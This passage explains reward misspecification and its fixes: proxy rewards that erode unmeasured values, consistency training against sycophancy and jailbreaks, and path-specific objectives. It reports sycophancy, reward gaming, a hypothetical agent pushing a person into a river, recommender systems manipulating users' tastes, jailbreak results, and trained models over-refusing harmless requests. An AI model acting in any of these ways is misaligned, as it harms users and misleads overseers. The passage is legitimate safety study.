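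| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Reward | Total the designer cares about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout, but the designer's total peaks at 20 and ends lower than it started.

The damage is limited here because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the damage can be arbitrarily large if the omitted attribute can fall far enough and if, loosely speaking, pushing the world far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Suppose the designer's utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), and x + y can be at most 0. An agent rewarded only for x keeps raising it at the expense of y, so the utility falls from −2 at x = y = 0 to about −148 at x = 5 and y = −5, and to about −22,000 at x = 10 and y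 = −10.

One repair is to make the agent keep the omitted attributes at their starting values, so that every gain in reward is a real gain. In the recommender example, this is safe but useless, because keeping diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units and the total stays at 16.

The designer can also change the reward while the agent is working. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell advise rewarding the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the extra utility per unit of resource spent. For the recommender, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s), or 0.5 at a value of 1 and about 0.07 at a value of 7. Rewarding revenue and engagement is therefore right until all four values reach 5. A designer who switches the system off at that point gets 20, the highest possible total. The method works only if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the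 designer to react.

A general penalty for changing things would avoid the need to list every object the robot shouldn't disturb, such as a vase, but it is hard to define. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent penalized for any departure from the starting state would also resist natural changes and other people's actions. It is better to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can also cause harm, for example if the robot suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box.

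### Not knowing and not valuing

Suppose a robot can carry a box along a left-hand route in 10 seconds or a right-hand route in 12. A vase stands on one of the two routes, with equal chance, and the robot breaks it if it goes that way. The designer considers a broken vase as bad as a delay of 20 seconds. The best policy then depends on whether the robot can see the vase and whether the reward counts it:

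| Robot sees the vase | Reward counts the vase | Best policy | Vases broken | Average cost to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Take the clear route | None | 11 |
| No | Yes | Go left | Half | 20 |
| Yes | No | Go left | Half | 20 |
| No | No | Go left | Half | 20 |

The blind robot with the right reward behaves exactly like the sighted robot whose reward ignores the vase. Giving the blind robot a camera lowers its cost from 20 to 11, so the value of information is 9. A robot whose reward ignores the vase gains nothing from a camera, because knowing where the vase is would not change its route. Only a different reward would change it, so a robot with neither a camera nor the right reward needs both.

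The two robots behave differently if the vase always stands on the left. The blind robot with the correct reward can learn this in training, and it always goes right, since taking 12 seconds is better than taking 10 and breaking the vase. The sighted robot with the wrong reward breaks the vase every time to save two seconds. An agent that doesn't know a variable's value still takes the damage into account when it hedges, while an agent whose reward gives the variable no weight may sacrifice it completely.

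Longer training also affects the two errors differently. The one-shot puck policy's average loss stays at 0.20 however long it trains, but the recommender's total rises to 20 and then falls to 14.1 as the system gets better at earning its reward.

The informed-versus-uninformed test can mislead a designer here. When the reward leaves out the vase, both policies score 10 seconds, so the vase looks like a nuisance variable. To notice the error, the designer has to record outcomes the reward doesn't include, such as the number of broken vases.

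### Training a language model to ignore a cue

Language models often change a correct answer when the user prefers a wrong one, a tendency called *sycophancy*. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to resist this. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its reasoning and answer.
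2. Add a sentence to the question in which the user suggests one of the answers, picked at random.
3. Train the model to give the recorded response to the altered question.

This is *consistency training*, which teaches a model to give similar responses to different versions of a prompt. It needs no correct answers, because the model's own response is the target. Like the randomly coloured mat in the puck example, the suggestion doesn't help predict the target, so the model learns to ignore it. This reverses the teacher-student training of walking robots, because a model that sees the suggestion learns to copy the same model without it.

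Chua and colleagues used 10,000 altered questions, plus 10,000 general instructions to keep the model from forgetting how to follow instructions. They then measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it toward that answer. The comparison model had extra training on its own answers to unaltered questions.

| Cue in the prompt | Original model | Comparison model | Consistency training |
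|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| An earlier example has the wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, the figures show how often the model changed its answer. Training reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% and the effect of the other cues by 37% on average, so the model learned to disregard more than the sentence it trained on. This helps if the other cues are also irrelevant.

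Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to several Google models and added a version that works on the model's internal calculations. While a language model reads a prompt, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every piece of text. The new version trains the model to minimize

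average over layers and positions of |h(altered prompt) − h₀(original prompt)|²

where h stands for the current model's activations and h₀ for those of the model before training. The average covers only the text at the end that both prompts share.

The researchers first checked that this could work by copying the activations for the original prompt into a small model as it read the altered prompt. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying.

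These are their results for two larger models. The last column gives accuracy on the same multiple-choice exam without a suggestion.

| Model | Training | Avoids the suggested wrong answer | Accuracy without a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 67.8% | 81.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Consistent answers | 79.5% | 82.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Consistent activations | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 86.0% | 90.3% |
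| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Consistent answers | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Consistent activations | 86.7% | 87.8% |

Both versions helped Gemma considerably without reducing its accuracy. Gemini, which was less sycophantic to begin with, improved less and lost one to three points of accuracy.

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt with an added cue as it would without the cue, so it also copies any faults in the model's responses without the cue. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied it to models they had deliberately made sycophantic. Training for consistent answers raised sycophancy by 10.0 percentage points on average, and training for consistent activations raised it by 18.8. They explain that these models often gave sycophantic answers to prompts without the cue too, so the training reinforced the fault.

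### When a cue ought to change the answer

Chua and Irpan and their colleagues tested their models only on wrong suggestions from users. A model that rejected every suggestion would get a perfect score, even though users are sometimes right.

Suppose a model gives a 50% chance to option A, 30% to option B and 10% each to C and D, and the user suggests B. If users name the right option 70% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly and unrelated to the model's, the chance that B is correct rises to 75%. The model should switch to B, as it should for any user who is right more than about 36% of the time. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

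Training on random suggestions is like training on users who guess, and it can teach the model to keep its mistakes. If the model alone answers 60% of four-option questions correctly, then in 10% of the training examples the random suggestion is right and the model's recorded answer is wrong, and in those examples the model learns to stick to the wrong answer. Irpan and colleagues describe training prompts in which the user always prefers an incorrect answer, so the suggestion rules out an option instead of supporting it.

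Facts about the user can matter even more than suggestions. Whether they do depends on the question, just as the relevance of a box's weight depended on what the robot could command:

| The user mentions | The question | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that the answer is 14 | The greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 | No, it is 7 |
| Being 8 years old | How much of a painkiller to take | Yes |
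| Having kidney disease | Whether ibuprofen is suitable | Yes |
| Having kidney disease | The capital of France | No |
| Being willing to take risks | How to invest long-term savings | Yes |

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for consistency as a general training goal but explicitly limit where it applies. They want a model to give the same answers to users of different backgrounds when background is irrelevant to the task, while keeping its ability to use legitimate context. For other cases they propose *equivariance*, meaning that a change in the prompt should produce a corresponding change in the answer. Rewriting "the black bowl" as "the red metal bowl" when the bowl's colour changes follows the same principle.

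It is easy to misjudge which details a model should ignore. In one of Africa and Mani's training examples, a user asks what to do with a small emergency fund. The altered prompt adds that the user will accept significant risks for higher returns, and the model learns to answer as if the user had not mentioned this. They had good reason to train it this way, because they had trained these models to give reckless financial advice, and consistent-answer training reduced misbehaviour in 95% of runs. Keeping an emergency fund safe is also sensible for most people. But someone investing for retirement could write the same sentence, and there it should affect the advice. A model that has only seen examples in which the sentence makes no difference may ignore it in both cases.

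Several studies have measured a related loss, in how models treat corrections and evidence:

- Chua and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake. Scores on a general test of instruction-following held steady, at 8.41 compared with 8.35 before training.
- *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested 1,000 cases in which a model had answered wrongly and the user then offered the right answer while sounding unsure. Models with ordinary fine-tuning against sycophancy accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's own method, which rewards careful reasoning, accepted 64.8% to 79.6%.
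- Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separate giving in to a user who offers no evidence from changing an answer because the user has supplied some. They found that suppressing the former can impair the latter.
- *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared models with and without simple measures against sycophancy. Models that deferred less to the user also took up less well-supported information, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download).

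Only the first of these results comes from consistency training, and none measures whether a model still uses a stated age or illness. Irpan and colleagues warn that their models might generalize wrongly by "ignoring too much information". Pres and colleagues call it an open empirical question when consistency makes a model more robust and when it makes the model harmfully rigid. A simple, direct test would be to ask medical questions with and without the user's age, before and after consistency training, and check whether the answers still change where they should.

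Irpan and colleagues measured one side effect when they trained models to resist *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer consistently cut the success rate of these attacks from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test. But the model also answered fewer harmless requests that looked harmful, 73.1% instead of 98.1% on one set of 105 prompts. Every target in this training set was a refusal, so the model may have learned to refuse more often rather than to ignore context. The team expects adding harmless examples to fix the problem.

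A language model that ignores a user's age resembles a robot that cannot observe the weight of a box. It answers as if the age were unknown, so the user gets no benefit from having mentioned it. Unlike a robot that must choose one force, the model can reduce this loss by covering several cases, such as one dose for adults and another for children, or by asking for the user's age. But a user who has already mentioned being 8 years old has to find the right line in an answer that covers several cases, and asking helps only if the model uses the reply.

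The fix is also different, because the age is already in the prompt and supplying it again doesn't help. The training examples have to include questions where the age changes the answer, with answers that reflect it. An agent that ignores a visible variable because of its training data needs different data, while one that can't observe the variable needs access to it and one that doesn't value it needs a different reward.

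### Ignoring something on purpose

Sometimes the designer wants an agent to leave part of the world out of its plans. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give the example of a recommender system that could earn more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable. The designer can't just reward the right tastes, because it is hard to write down which tastes people ought to have. They call something *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy for a determined agent to manipulate. People's political beliefs may be another example.

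Their solution changes how the designer calculates the reward for an action. Write a for the action, Z(a) for the delicate state that would follow from it, and U for the total reward. An ordinary agent chooses a to maximize the average of

U(a, Z(a))

An agent with a *path-specific objective* instead maximizes the average of

U(a, Z(ā))

where ā is a default action. The agent gets credit for what its action achieves directly, but none for what it achieves by changing the delicate state.

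In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns no points but clears the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. With the path-specific objective, the calculation treats the person as still blocking the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way.

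If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent sees this and takes the short way. It still tracks the person's position and reacts to it, but has no incentive to control that position. Hiding the position would be a poor substitute, because an agent that can't see the person could still push first and then take the short way. In this example, an agent with the wrong reward can behave worse when it knows more, because if it didn't know that pushing clears the path, it would go the long way round.

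The designer has to estimate how the delicate state would have developed under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a policy the designer trusts, using a rule for how the state normally changes, or assuming that the state stays the same. For effects that unfold over several steps, the designer can't find the right values from experiments alone and needs a simulator or further assumptions.

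In a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, all three options slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics more often.

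Removing the incentive is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects of ordinary behaviour are unlikely to harm it. A path-specific objective would not protect the vase on the left-hand route, because the robot doesn't break it in order to get past. The route takes 10 seconds even if the calculation assumes that the vase stays whole. A penalty for broken vases would work better there, since the designer knows exactly what should happen to the vase.
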